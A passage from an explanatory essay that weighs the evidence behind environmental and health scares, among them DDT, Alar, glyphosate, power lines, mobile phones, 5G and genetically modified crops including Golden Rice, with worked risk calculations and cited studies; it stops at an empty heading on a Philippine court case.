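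The best evidence about birds of prey came after Carson's book. She had reported that bald eagles were raising few young, but nobody knew why. In 1967 the British ornithologist Derek Ratcliffe compared peregrine falcon eggs that collectors had taken over many decades. He found that the shells had abruptly become almost a fifth lighter for their size in the late 1940s, soon after DDT came into use. Joseph Hickey and Daniel Anderson found a similar change in American eggs in 1968.

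The timing could still have been a coincidence, so American government scientists fed captive birds DDE, which DDT turns into inside an animal. The mallards laid eggs with thinner shells that cracked more often. Kestrels that ate food with about three parts per million of DDE laid eggs with shells about 10% thinner. DDE barely affected chickens, so tests on poultry alone would have missed the problem.

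Birds of prey also receive the largest doses, because DDE builds up at each step of the food chain. In the contiguous United States, nesting bald eagles rose from about 400 pairs in 1963 to nearly 10,000 in 2007. Laws against shooting eagles also helped, so the end of DDT does not explain the whole recovery. But the old eggs and the feeding experiments also point to DDT, so Carson's claim counts as vindicated for birds of prey, though it was exaggerated for songbirds.

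Carson was also right to warn that insects would become resistant to insecticides, and some already had when she wrote. Houseflies were surviving DDT by the late 1940s, and she reported that the number of resistant species of malaria mosquito had risen from 5 in 1956 to 28 by early 1960. Spraying kills the vulnerable insects and leaves the resistant ones to breed, so heavier use makes an insecticide useless sooner.

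Carson was least reliable on cancer. According to Mazur, she relied heavily on Wilhelm Hueper of the National Cancer Institute, who expected industrial chemicals to cause a "catastrophic" epidemic and did not accept that smoking was the main reason for the rise in lung cancer. The epidemic he expected did not occur. Between 1973 and 1987, the age-adjusted American cancer rate rose 14.6% and the age-adjusted death rate from cancer rose 5.4%. Smoking and better diagnosis explain much of the increase. Carson also believed that natural carcinogens were rare, but many plants produce chemicals that cause cancer in rodents.

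The claim that pesticides were a major cause of human cancer was exaggerated. DDT causes tumours in rats and mice, but studies of people have had conflicting results, so it is still unclear whether DDT causes a small number of human cancers.

### Did the DDT ban cause mass malaria deaths?

In June 1972 William Ruckelshaus, head of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), cancelled nearly all remaining uses of DDT on American crops, effective at the end of that year. His order exempted public health and quarantine uses and a few minor crops, and manufacturers could still export DDT.

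Critics have blamed Carson and her followers for millions of malaria deaths. They have a serious point about DDT's value, because it had saved millions of lives by killing mosquitoes. Mazur also writes that some poorer countries copied the 1972 American ban and soon had more malaria. But Carson never asked for a total ban, and the most famous resurgence of malaria began too early for the American ban to have caused it.

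Sri Lanka cut its malaria cases from nearly 3 million a year in the 1940s to 17 in 1963. The government then stopped most of its spraying because the disease had almost gone, and by 1969 there were more than 500,000 cases a year. This resurgence was an example of the preparedness paradox, and it came three years before the American ban. Sri Lanka went back to DDT but had to switch to another insecticide in the 1970s because mosquitoes had become resistant. By 1969, the World Health Organization (WHO) had also given up its campaign to eradicate malaria worldwide.

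South Africa is a better example for the critics. In 1996 it replaced DDT with a different class of insecticides, partly because of environmental concerns. A mosquito species resistant to the new insecticides returned, and by 2000 the country had more than 60,000 malaria cases a year, several times as many as in 1995. Cases fell sharply after it brought DDT back, although a new drug introduced at about the same time also helped.

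The 1972 ban on DDT did not apply abroad and allowed exports for disease control, so the claim that it caused mass malaria deaths is unfounded. The broader charge against environmental campaigners is exaggerated, but pressure from them and from aid donors probably did lead to deaths where DDT still worked and the alternatives did not. Restrictions on farm use may have saved some lives, because spraying crops helped to breed resistant mosquitoes. The 2001 Stockholm Convention restricts DDT internationally but still allows it for disease control.

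### Alar and the arithmetic of animal tests

Scientists could feed DDE to kestrels because kestrels were the birds in danger. They cannot deliberately give people a suspected carcinogen, so they give it to rodents and extrapolate. The usual formula is

lifetime risk = dose × potency

The dose is the average amount a person takes in each day, in milligrams per kilogram of body weight. The potency is the extra lifetime risk of cancer per unit of dose. If 1 milligram per kilogram a day gave tumours to an extra 10% of animals, the potency would be 0.1.

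A typical animal test has about 50 animals of each sex at each dose, far too few to reveal a risk of one in a thousand. Researchers therefore use doses close to the most the animals can tolerate and draw a straight line from the results down to zero. This assumes that risk falls in proportion to dose, which is usually a cautious assumption. If the body can repair all the damage from a small dose, that dose poses no risk.

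The best-known dispute over this method concerned Alar, a chemical that kept apples on the tree longer and made them redder and firmer. Alar breaks down into UDMH, especially when processors heat apples to make juice or sauce. In February 1989 the CBS programme *60 Minutes* broadcast a report on Alar based on a study by the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group. Many parents stopped giving their children apples.

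HuffPost's *The True Alar Story III*, which defends the NRDC, gives its estimate as 250 cancers per million exposed children, compared with the EPA's 45 per million people. The EPA used a potency for UDMH of about 0.9. An average intake of 0.00005 milligrams per kilogram a day, which is one microgram for a 20-kilogram child, reproduces its figure:

0.00005 × 0.9 = 0.000045, or 45 in a million

The NRDC used a potency of 8.9, about ten times higher. The final estimates differed by less than that because the groups calculated exposure differently. The NRDC counted only what children ate before age six and used more recent diet data, while the EPA treated everyone as an adult.

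The NRDC's exposure data may have been better, but its potency figure, which came from studies by the researcher Bela Toth, was weaker. An expert panel had told the EPA in 1985 that Toth's data were inadequate for calculating a risk, according to a report by the American Council on Science and Health, an advocacy group that opposed the Alar scare (ACSH, 2009).

The EPA's own potency figure was also uncertain. In the newer UDMH study, according to ACSH, 80% of the male mice died early from poisoning, not cancer. Alar's manufacturer, Uniroyal, made a similar complaint about mice that drank water containing Alar. The Los Angeles Times article *It's About Apples, and Growers' Attempt to Make Them Redder* reports that EPA auditors agreed the dose had been too high but still thought the agency was probably underestimating the potency.

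Uniroyal also objected that the EPA converted animal doses into human ones by body surface area instead of weight. For a 30-gram mouse and a 70-kilogram adult, that choice alone makes the estimated human risk about 13 times higher. Exposure was uncertain too. After the broadcast, the EPA raised its estimate of the share of apples treated with Alar from 4% to as much as 15%, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Agency Admits Underestimating Exposure to Cancer-Causing Chemical*.

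No study of people could have settled the argument. In a group of a million, about 400,000 will get cancer anyway, and chance alone typically makes two groups that size differ by about 700 cases, enough to hide an extra 45 or even 250.

The EPA had been moving against Alar before the programme, although the NRDC complained that the agency had backed down from earlier proposals. The EPA's *Daminozide (Alar) Pesticide Canceled for Food Uses* says the agency proposed in May 1989 to end all food uses, partly because of early results from the mouse study. Uniroyal stopped selling Alar for use on American food crops that June. Later that year, a British advisory committee concluded that Alar posed no risk to consumers. After the mouse study was completed, the EPA roughly halved its potency estimate, to about a twentieth of the NRDC's.

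The NRDC's estimate was therefore exaggerated, but whether Alar caused any human cancers remains unresolved. A lifetime risk of about 23 in a million, half the EPA's first figure, would mean roughly 80 cancers a year among 250 million Americans. A ban might therefore be worthwhile for the country even though each person would gain almost nothing, as in Rose's prevention paradox. Giving up a chemical that mainly improved the look and storage of apples was a reasonable precaution. However, The Scientist's *Man-Made and Natural Carcinogens* describes a fair objection to the panic from the biochemist Bruce Ames, who pointed out that food is full of natural chemicals that also cause tumours in rodents, and few parents worried about those.

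### Glyphosate and the cancer agency's classes

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the WHO, groups suspected causes of cancer by the strength of the evidence, not the size of the risk.

| IARC group | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carcinogenic to humans | Tobacco smoke, processed meat |
| 2A | Probably carcinogenic | DDT, glyphosate, red meat |
| 2B | Possibly carcinogenic | Power-frequency magnetic fields, radio waves |
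| 3 | Not classifiable | Substances with too little evidence either way |

Smoking causes far more cancer than bacon, though both are group 1 carcinogens. News reports that leave out this difference in risk can make a weak carcinogen sound as dangerous as a strong one.

IARC put glyphosate, the weedkiller long sold as Roundup, in group 2A in 2015. The EPA has consistently concluded that it is not likely to cause cancer. The conclusions differ partly because the agencies address different questions. IARC asks whether a substance can cause cancer at some dose, while the EPA asks whether it is likely to do so when people use it as the label directs. The agencies also disagree about how to interpret the same studies.

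The human evidence on glyphosate is mixed. A cohort study records people's exposures and then tracks who falls ill. One that followed about 54,000 American pesticide applicators reported results in 2018 for non-Hodgkin lymphoma, the cancer at issue in most of the lawsuits. The heaviest users of glyphosate had a relative risk of 0.87 (95% confidence interval 0.64 to 1.20). A relative risk of 1 means no difference from the comparison group, and the interval gives the range of values reasonably compatible with the data. The following year, a pooled analysis of the most heavily exposed people in several studies reported a relative risk of 1.41 (1.13 to 1.75).

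In November 2025 a journal retracted an influential review from 2000 that had found glyphosate safe. According to Science Media Centre's *Glyphosate safety paper retracted after 25 years*, internal documents had shown that employees of Monsanto, the manufacturer, wrote much of the review without being listed as authors. Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Retraction of the Landmark Glyphosate Safety Publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*, call for the journal to reverse its decision. The retraction is a good reason to distrust the review but does not show that glyphosate causes cancer. The EPA said its next assessment would not rely on the paper, according to The New Lede's *Citing “serious ethical concerns,” journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study* (2025).

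The claim that heavy use of glyphosate causes lymphoma remains unresolved, and the courts have not settled it. In June 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled by seven votes to two that people cannot sue under state law because an EPA-approved label lacks a cancer warning. The case depended on who has authority over labels (Hjelmaas, *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*). In November a Missouri court nevertheless approved a settlement under which Bayer, which now owns Monsanto, will pay up to $7.25 billion over two decades (Scripps News, *Court approves $7.25 billion settlement with Bayer*, 2026).

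### Power lines and childhood leukaemia

In 1979 Nancy Wertheimer and Ed Leeper published a study comparing the electrical wiring outside the homes of Denver children who had died of cancer with the wiring outside the homes of healthy children. The children with cancer were two to three times as likely to have lived near wires that seemed to carry high currents. But they did not measure the magnetic fields inside the homes, and they often knew which homes belonged to the children with cancer when they assessed the wiring.

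They used a case-control study, which starts with people who already have a disease and compares their past exposure with that of people who do not. This method suits rare diseases such as childhood leukaemia, because a cohort study would have to follow a huge number of children to find a few cases.

Later researchers measured or calculated the fields. In 2000 Anders Ahlbom and colleagues pooled the original records from nine studies. They found little or no extra risk below 0.4 microteslas, a level that fewer than 1% of the homes reached. Above it they had 44 children with leukaemia and 62 without. Below it they had 3,203 with leukaemia and 10,338 without. The basic comparison is

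(44 / 3,203) / (62 / 10,338) ≈ 2.3

The relative risk was 2.00 (1.27 to 3.13) after adjustment for differences between the children. That year, Sander Greenland and colleagues pooled a partly overlapping set of studies and found a relative risk of 1.7 (1.2 to 2.3) for fields above 0.3 microteslas.

These results are unlikely to be due to chance, but bias could plausibly explain them. Researchers had to persuade the families of healthy children to take part, and poorer families, who may be more likely to live near power lines, often refuse. The studies may therefore have included too few healthy children from high-field homes. If about 140 of the healthy children had lived in such homes instead of 62, the basic association would disappear. Nobody has found a way for such weak fields to cause leukaemia, and most animal experiments have found no effect.

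A 2014 British study makes the magnetic-field explanation look weaker. Among children born within 200 metres of a high-voltage line, the relative risk of leukaemia fell from 4.5 in the 1960s, a figure based on very few cases, to 0.7 in the 2000s. Power lines kept producing magnetic fields throughout that period, so something else about the families or homes near them may have changed.

The fear that power lines were causing a large share of childhood cancer was exaggerated. It remains unresolved whether the pooled results reflect a real effect, but even if they do, it would account for only a few per cent of childhood leukaemia, because so few children live in such strong fields.

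### Mobile phones and brain tumours

Mobile phones use radio waves, which are too weak to break chemical bonds and damage DNA directly. They can warm tissue, but safety limits keep the heating small. The head receives most of the energy during a call, so researchers have concentrated on brain tumours, particularly glioma, the most common malignant kind.

The largest case-control study, Interphone, covered 13 countries and published its main results in 2010. Regular phone users seemed to have less glioma than other people, probably because healthy people without phones were less willing to take part. But the heaviest users, who reported at least 1,640 hours of calls, had 40% more glioma. The following year IARC put radio waves in group 2B, mainly because Interphone and a series of Swedish case-control studies had found links to glioma.

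The Interphone study asked people with brain tumours to recall years of phone calls. Feychting, Schüz and colleagues (2024), in *Mobile phone use and brain tumour risk*, point out that its heaviest users overstated their calls more than fourfold compared with operators' records. *Ecological Analysis of Spatiotemporal Patterns in Brain Tumor Incidence* replies that random errors usually hide a risk instead of creating one. This is true if patients and healthy people make similar errors. But Feychting and colleagues cite a simulation in which patients' errors varied more widely, and this created an apparent risk among the heaviest users when none existed.

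Cohort studies avoid this problem by recording phone use before anyone falls ill. A Danish study followed 420,095 phone subscribers through the national cancer register. It had no data on how much each person called, and it counted people with company phones, who were probably some of the heaviest users, as non-subscribers.

Feychting and colleagues designed their study, COSMOS, to improve on earlier studies. They recruited 264,574 adults in five countries, asked about their past phone use and used operators' records to correct the answers. During a median follow-up of about seven years, 149 participants developed glioma. *The effect of exposure to radiofrequency fields on cancer risk*, a separate project for the WHO by Karipidis, Baaken and colleagues, combined results from 63 papers.

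| Study | Group | Relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Interphone | Regular users | 0.81 (0.70–0.94) |
| Interphone | At least 1,640 reported hours of calls | 1.40 (1.03–1.89) |
| Danish cohort | Subscribers for 10 years or more, all brain tumours | 0.66 (0.44–0.95) |
| COSMOS | Heaviest tenth, at least 1,908 hours | 1.07 (0.62–1.86) |
| COSMOS | Users for 15 years or more | 0.97 (0.62–1.52) |
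| COSMOS and earlier cohorts | Users for 10 years or more | 0.94 (0.84–1.04) |
| Karipidis and colleagues | Users compared with non-users | 1.01 (0.89–1.13) |

The figures are for glioma unless noted otherwise. The Danish figures come from *The Controversy about a Possible Relationship between Mobile Phone Use and Cancer*.

The combined cohorts make an average increase in glioma of more than about 4% unlikely among people who have used phones for at least ten years. In COSMOS, about 81 people per million developed glioma each year, so a 4% increase would mean about three extra cases per million a year. For the heaviest tenth of users, COSMOS alone cannot exclude an increase of 86%, or about 70 extra cases per million a year. These limits account only for chance, so an undetected bias could make them wrong.

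National cancer statistics provide a separate check. By 2021 the United States had 361 million phone subscriptions, more than one per person, but *Trends in Malignant and Benign Brain Tumor Incidence and Mobile Phone Use* found that rates of most brain tumours had been stable since 2000. If ten years of phone use raised the risk of glioma by half, rates should by now have risen by nearly half. Karipidis and colleagues cite three simulations that ruled out an effect of that size. Trends are less useful for detecting a small effect in a few people. If phones raised the risk by 40% in only a tenth of the population, the national rate would rise by 4%, which a change in diagnosis could hide.

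Critics reject much of this work. Moskowitz, Frank and colleagues, in *COSMOS*, call the COSMOS cohort study methodologically flawed, and Microwave News, in *COSMOS* (2024), objects that the study did not report separately on glioblastoma, the most aggressive glioma. Glioblastomas made up about 70% of the gliomas, so a large increase in them would probably have raised the total. Phone companies paid for part of the study, though under agreements meant to guarantee the scientists' independence.

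*The WHO-commissioned systematic reviews on health effects of radiofrequency radiation* (2025) argues that the WHO's reviews give no assurance of safety. That is a fair warning about the limits of the evidence, since no study can prove a risk is zero, but it is a much weaker claim than saying that phones cause cancer.

### The rat studies

The critics' best support comes from a different WHO-commissioned review, *Effects of radiofrequency electromagnetic field exposure on cancer in laboratory animal studies* (Mevissen, Ducray and colleagues, 2025). It reported with high certainty that radio waves increase glioma and a rare heart tumour called malignant schwannoma in animals, but found no evidence of an effect in most other organs.

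Much of the evidence on heart tumours comes from a large US National Toxicology Program study that exposed rats' whole bodies to phone signals for about nine hours a day for two years. At the highest dose, 5 or 6 of 90 male rats developed heart schwannomas, depending on signal type, compared with none of the 90 unexposed males. That dose was 75 times the usual whole-body limit for the public. Female rats showed no clear increase, and the exposed males lived longer than the unexposed ones, which is hard to explain if the signals were harming them.

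Australia's radiation protection agency, ARPANSA, saw no reason to change its safety advice. Its *Commentary on the systematic review of radiofrequency field exposure and animal cancer* says that German and Swiss experts have also criticised the review, mainly for concentrating on positive results and not weighing the evidence as a whole. It adds that Mevissen and colleagues have conceded many of the errors that another group of critics found. Mevissen's team has defended its methods in a separate reply, *Methodologically solid and analytically rigorous*. ARPANSA is not neutral, since Karipidis works there, but its objections are more convincing because experts in several countries agree.

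As with Alar, the rats received a far higher dose than people do. For phones, though, researchers also have data on hundreds of thousands of users, which should count for more. The claim that ordinary phone use causes a substantial amount of brain cancer is unfounded. Researchers have not settled whether decades of very heavy use slightly raise the risk.

### 5G and electromagnetic sensitivity

5G networks began to spread in 2019, so there are no long-term studies of cancer among 5G users. Most 5G networks use frequencies close to those of older networks. Some use much higher frequencies, which penetrate the skin by no more than about a millimetre, so they are even less likely to affect the brain. When the British regulator Ofcom measured signals near 5G masts in early 2020, the highest total from all mobile signals was about 1.5% of the international safety limit, and 5G signals alone never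 exceeded 0.04% of the limit.

Karipidis and colleagues found moderate-certainty evidence that living near older broadcasting or mobile phone masts does not increase childhood leukaemia. There is less research on the highest 5G frequencies, and according to *Comment on "5G mobile networks and health"*, an earlier review by Karipidis left out important findings. Exposure is so low that 5G masts causing cancer at a substantial rate is implausible, but whether the newest frequencies have a small effect is unresolved because long-term data are lacking.

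In the spring of 2020 a rumour circulated that 5G caused COVID-19 or helped it to spread. Arsonists attacked dozens of masts in Britain, including one that served a temporary hospital in Birmingham, and people threatened telephone engineers in the street. The claim was unfounded, because radio waves cannot carry or create a virus, and COVID-19 spread quickly in countries with no 5G network.

Other people report headaches, tiredness or burning skin near phones and masts. These symptoms usually begin within minutes or hours, so researchers can test this claim much faster than a claim about cancer. In a blinded test, neither the volunteer nor the experimenter knows whether the transmitter is on. In a study published in 2006, James Rubin and colleagues tested 60 people who reported sensitivity to mobile phones. Of these people, 60% believed a phone signal was present when there was one, and 63%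 believed this when there was none.

Many of the volunteers developed symptoms in both conditions, and some felt so ill that they left the experiment. Reviews of dozens of similar tests have found no reliable evidence that people can detect the weak radio signals or that the signals cause their symptoms. The symptoms are real, but expecting to feel ill seems to be enough to cause them, so a warning about a harmless mast can make some people unwell.

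## Field trials and cost estimates: the backlash against genetically modified crops

Scientists could test how genetically modified (GM) crops affect wildlife by sowing half a field with the GM crop and half with an ordinary variety, then counting what lived in each half. This was easier than studying pesticides or phone signals, because scientists cannot run the decisive experiment on people.

A GM crop carries genes that scientists have inserted into its DNA, often from another species. American farmers began growing such crops widely in 1996, and two traits have dominated since. Herbicide-tolerant crops survive a weedkiller, usually glyphosate, so farmers can spray a whole field and kill only the weeds. Insect-resistant crops contain a gene from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt) and make a protein that kills certain caterpillars and beetles. ISAAA, an organisation that promotes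 GM crops, says in *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026) that mammals digest this protein quickly and lack the gut receptors it acts on.

Opponents warned that GM food would make people ill, that the crops would harm wildlife, and that patents would leave farmers dependent on a few corporations.

### Food safety

In August 1998 the biochemist Árpád Pusztai, of the Rowett Research Institute in Scotland, said on British television that GM potatoes had stunted rats' growth and weakened their immune systems. The potatoes were an experimental line with a snowdrop gene that protects against insects, and no company sold them as food. His institute suspended him, and in 1999 a Royal Society review found the experiment too flawed to support any conclusion.

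*The Lancet* published part of the work that October. Pusztai and his colleague Stanley Ewen had fed groups of six rats for ten days on GM potatoes, ordinary potatoes, or ordinary potatoes with added snowdrop protein. They reported changes in the gut lining and attributed some of them to the process of genetic modification itself. But the GM potatoes also differed from the ordinary ones in starch, sugar and protein content, which could have affected the gut.

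In September 2012 the French biologist Gilles-Éric Séralini published photographs of rats with large tumours. His team had kept 200 rats for two years. Some ate glyphosate-tolerant maize, some drank water containing the weedkiller Roundup, and some had both. He reported that the treated rats had more tumours and died earlier than the untreated ones. But each group had only ten animals of each sex, and this strain often develops tumours without any treatment. If half of untreated rats get tumours, a group of ten will have seven or more cases about 17% of the time. With nine treated groups, the chance that at least one has seven or more cases is about 82%.

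The journal retracted the paper in November 2013. Its editor found no fraud but called the results inconclusive, and another journal republished the paper the following year. A later two-year study funded by the European Union used 50 rats of each sex per group and found no harm from the same maize.

In 2016 a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reviewed about 900 publications and found no substantiated evidence that food from GM crops was riskier than other food. It also compared disease trends in North America, where people had eaten GM food since the 1990s, with those in western Europe, where they had eaten little. It found no difference in rates of cancer, obesity or kidney disease that GM food would explain. Such a comparison could miss a small effect, and a crop with a new trait still needs its own tests. But the claim that the GM foods on sale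 were making people ill is unfounded. The dispute over whether the herbicide glyphosate causes cancer mainly concerns the people who spray it.

### Butterflies and weeds

In May 1999 John Losey and two colleagues at Cornell University reported in *Nature* that pollen from Bt maize could kill monarch butterfly caterpillars. These caterpillars eat only milkweed, which often grows in and around maize fields. In the laboratory, 44% of the caterpillars on leaves dusted with Bt pollen died within four days, while none died on leaves with ordinary pollen or no pollen. The experiment established that the pollen could be poisonous, but Losey's team had not measured how much pollen they put on the leaves or how much a caterpillar would encounter in a field.

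Other researchers studied whether Bt maize pollen harmed monarchs in the field, and published their results in 2001. Only one type of Bt maize had highly toxic pollen. It covered less than 2% of the American maize area, and its makers soon withdrew it. Pollen from the main types did no detectable harm in the short term at the densities usually found on milkweed. In a 2004 study, 24% fewer caterpillars reached adulthood after longer exposure, but so few monarchs would encounter those conditions that the estimated extra mortality was about 0.6%. The warning that Bt pollen threatened the monarch was therefore exaggerated.

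Herbicide-tolerant crops were probably the greater danger to monarchs, because farmers spray them with glyphosate, which kills milkweed. John Pleasants and Karen Oberhauser estimated that the American Midwest lost 58% of its milkweed between 1999 and 2010. Scientists still disagree about how much of the monarch's decline the loss of milkweed explains, since bad weather and deaths during migration also matter.

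Britain tested herbicide-tolerant GM crops in its Farm Scale Evaluations, whose results were published in 2003 and 2005. For each crop, researchers split at least about 60 fields in half and randomly chose which half would get the GM variety. Both halves had the same farmer, the same weather and similar soil, so the comparison was much fairer than one between GM farms and ordinary farms.

| Crop | GM half compared with the conventional half |
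|---|---|
| Beet | Fewer weeds and weed seeds, fewer bees and butterflies |
| Spring oilseed rape | Fewer weeds and weed seeds, fewer butterflies |
| Winter oilseed rape | Similar total weeds but fewer broad-leaved ones, fewer bees and butterflies |
| Maize | More weeds and weed seeds, more bees and butterflies at some times of year |

The results differed because farmers used different weedkillers. They sprayed most of the conventional maize with atrazine or similar chemicals, which killed more weeds than the spray used on the GM half. The EU was about to ban atrazine, and a later analysis suggested that the ban would reduce but not eliminate GM maize's advantage.

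The warning about farmland wildlife proved right for beet and oilseed rape under British conditions, but wrong for maize. The trials did not last long enough to show whether birds that eat weed seeds would decline. They also do not support a general verdict on genetic modification, because a conventionally bred crop that tolerated the same weedkiller would presumably have had the same effect.

### Resistance

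Critics also correctly predicted that heavy use of one weedkiller, glyphosate, would produce resistant weeds. In 1997 scientists at Monsanto, which sold glyphosate and the crops that tolerated it, argued that this was unlikely because resistance had been so hard to engineer in crops. Resistant horseweed appeared in Delaware soybean fields in 2000. More than 50 weed species worldwide now have glyphosate-resistant populations, although some arose where nobody grew GM crops. Many farmers have returned to older weedkillers.

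American regulators acted on the similar warning about insects by requiring farmers to plant some ordinary crop near their Bt crop as a refuge. Suppose one in 1,000 copies of a gene carries resistance, and an insect needs two resistant copies to survive on the Bt crop. Only one insect in a million (0.001²) will have both. It will probably mate with one of the many susceptible insects from the refuge, and their offspring will each have only one resistant copy and die on the Bt crop.

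The pink bollworm, a cotton pest, allows a rough comparison of what happened with and without widespread refuges. In Arizona, where farmers planted refuges of non-Bt cotton, the pest remained susceptible to Bt cotton from 1996 to 2005. In India, where few farmers did, it became resistant within about a decade of Bt cotton's arrival in 2002. The warning about resistance therefore proved correct in India, while Arizona's refuges averted the problem for years. The entomologist Bruce Tabashnik and his colleagues counted 26 cases worldwide, up to 2020, in which resistance had made a Bt crop less effective in the field.

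### Profits and dependence

*A Meta-Analysis of the Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops* (Klümper and Qaim, 2014) combined 147 studies of farms and field trials. On average, GM crops raised yields by 22% and profits by 68%, and cut pesticide use by 37%. Profits can rise much more than yields because costs barely change. If a farmer sells a crop for $100 and spends $70 growing it, a 22% larger harvest and 3% higher costs raise the profit from $30 to about $50.

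Insect-resistant crops accounted for almost all the reduction in pesticide use, and gains were larger in poorer countries. In the United States, the National Academies found no sign that GM crops had sped up the growth of average yields.

Many of the studies compared farmers who had chosen GM seed with farmers who had not, and more skilled farmers may have been quicker to adopt it. A trial in Bangladesh avoided this problem by choosing at random which villages received Bt aubergine seed. Farmers in those villages harvested about 50% more than the others and spent over a third less on pesticides.

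Farmers can still fall into debt even when average profits rise. In the Philippines, Bt maize seed costs about twice as much as conventional hybrid seed, according to ISAAA, although surveys in four provinces found 30% higher productivity. Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice* (2026) quotes an officer of MASIPAG, a Filipino network of farmers, scientists and campaign groups, who fears that corporate-owned seed could trap smallholders in debt.

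Critics were right to warn about corporate control of seed. A few companies now sell about half of the world's commercial seed, and in 2013 the US Supreme Court ruled that farmers may not grow new seed from patented soybeans without permission. But many maize farmers depended on seed companies before GM crops, because they bought new hybrid seed every year. The prediction that GM crops would ruin farmers was exaggerated. The claim that Bt cotton caused a wave of suicides among Indian farmers is unfounded, because their suicide rate did not surge after the crop arrived.

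### How restrictions spread

From October 1998 to May 2004 the European Union approved no new GM crops. Several governments blocked every application, although no EU law banned the crops. In 2003 the EU required labels on food in which more than 0.9% of any ingredient was GM. Many supermarkets avoided the labels by removing GM ingredients. Europe still imports large quantities of GM soya for animal feed, and meat from animals that ate it needs no label. Since 2015 member states have been able to ban the growing of approved GM crops, and more than half have done so.

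Other countries paid attention to Europe's stance on GM crops, partly because they sold food there. In 2002 Zambia refused American GM maize as food aid during a severe shortage, citing concerns about health and its exports. Kenya banned imports of GM food in November 2012, soon after Séralini's paper appeared, and kept the ban for almost nine years after the journal retracted the paper.

In 2010, India's environment minister stopped the release of Bt aubergine, which the country's regulator had approved, because he saw strong public opposition and no scientific consensus. A commentary in Genetic Literacy Project's *Rollout of Vitamin A enhanced GMO Golden Rice in the Philippines blocked* (2024) instead attributes the decision to serious health concerns from field trials. Farmers in neighbouring Bangladesh have grown Bt aubergine since 2014.

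### What did the delay of Golden Rice cost?

Supporters of GM crops argue that such restrictions kill people, and their main example is Golden Rice. Ordinary rice grains contain no beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Young children who get too little vitamin A can go blind or die of infections such as measles. In 1999 Swiss and German researchers produced a prototype with added genes that put beta-carotene in the grain and turned it yellow. *Genetically Modified and Gene-Edited Organisms* reports that farmers who earn less than $10,000 a year from the rice pay no royalties.

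Wesseler and Zilberman (2014), in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, estimated what ten years of delay had cost India. They counted healthy life years, which include both years lost to early death and years lived with a disability. In outline, the calculation is

loss = yearly burden × share the rice would remove × years of delay

Vitamin A deficiency cost India about 2.3 million healthy life years annually. Wesseler and Zilberman used a pessimistic scenario from an earlier study, in which the rice would save about 204,000 of these, or 9%. Over ten years that comes to

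2.3 million × 0.09 × 10 ≈ 2 million

They then gave less weight to later years, at a rate of 3% a year, which reduced the total to 1.4 million.

Wesseler and Zilberman also estimated how large a hidden cost the Indian government must have feared to justify the delay. Valuing a life year at $500, they calculated that introducing the rice in 2002 would have brought a net benefit of $2.76 billion. A government might still wait if it suspected a hidden cost and expected to learn more. They assumed an average wait of ten years and an even chance that the fear would prove groundless, which made waiting worth about $1.07 billion. The delay could therefore be justified only by a hidden cost of more than 2.76 − 1.07 ≈ $1.7 billion. They called this figure an indicator of the opposition's economic power.

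Both results depend on the assumption that India could have introduced a useful Golden Rice in 2002. OtherWords' *Let Them Eat Golden GMO Rice* objects that people would then have needed 20 pounds of it a day to get enough vitamin A. *Genetically Modified Plants* reports a lower figure from critics. They assumed that each gram of dry rice supplied 0.33 micrograms of vitamin A and that an adult needs 750 micrograms a day:

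750 / 0.33 ≈ 2,270 grams

In 2005, researchers announced a second version with 23 times as much carotenoid. By the same calculation, the amount needed is about 100 grams a day, which is realistic even for a child. The critics' figures also understated the benefit of the early rice, since people get some vitamin A from other foods. But the early rice would still have done much less good than the second version, which made Golden Rice a plausible remedy.

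Breeding caused further delay. In Philippine trials, the line that developers first chose yielded less than the local rice, so they switched to another. They did not apply for permission to sell the rice as food in the Philippines until February 2017, according to the Philippine Court of Appeals (2024). Wesseler and Zilberman blame regulation for the delay, and regulation did make every stage of breeding slower and more expensive. Activists also destroyed a trial plot in 2013. Nobody can separate these causes exactly, but if opposition accounted for three of the ten years, the loss before discounting falls from 2 million life years to about 600,000.

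There is also little evidence about how well the rice would work in ordinary kitchens. A study of Chinese children found that their bodies used its beta-carotene as effectively as beta-carotene in oil. The journal retracted the study in 2015 because the researchers could not show that they had obtained proper consent, which does not make the measurements wrong. But beta-carotene breaks down in storage, and the body needs fat to absorb it. Greiner (2016), in *Don’t Eat the Yellow Rice*, criticizes supporters for promoting the rice without large trials to show whether it reduced deficiency in practice.

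Uptake is uncertain too. In a survey of 333 Filipino adults, confidence that shops would stock the rice was one of the strongest predictors of willingness to eat it, according to ISAAA's *Building Public Trust and Improving Market Access Could Strengthen Golden Rice Acceptance* (2026). The pessimistic Indian scenario allowed for low uptake, so this uncertainty is a bigger problem for estimates with more optimistic assumptions.

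Estimates of deaths from the delay to Golden Rice depend heavily on the assumed death rate from vitamin A deficiency. In a newer estimate, reported in Reason's *Over 100,000 Kids Have Died Due to Greenpeace Blocking Genetically Enhanced Rice* (2026), the researcher Abi Olvera calculates that the delay killed about 106,000 children over two decades, or some 5,000 a year. The Global Burden of Disease study attributes only about 17,000 deaths worldwide to vitamin A deficiency in 2021, while the figures behind the Indian estimate put the toll at about 71,600 children a year in India alone. Deaths were higher in earlier years, but to save 5,000 lives in 2021, Golden Rice would have had to prevent nearly a third of that year's deaths from the deficiency.

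Some critics reject the whole approach. *From disagreements to dialogue*, a review of the debate, distinguishes cost-benefit studies from a body of work on "equity and holism". MASIPAG makes the second kind of argument against a newer GM rice, saying that malnutrition comes from poverty, high prices and low wages, and needs economic remedies instead of "techno-fixes". This is a good reason to compare Golden Rice with vitamin capsules, fortified food and higher incomes, but a weaker reason to forbid it, since a child can benefit from better rice while the family is still poor.

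Replying to their critics in *Golden Rice*, Wesseler and Zilberman (2016) maintained that misguided regulation had led to the loss of millions of healthy life years. They overstate the loss for the decade after 2002, because they blame opponents for years when breeders had no suitable rice to offer. It is unresolved whether the delay has caused a smaller number of deaths, but it probably has if the rice works roughly as its developers expect. Under the cost-loss rule, those lost benefits count toward the cost of precaution.

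### The Philippine court case

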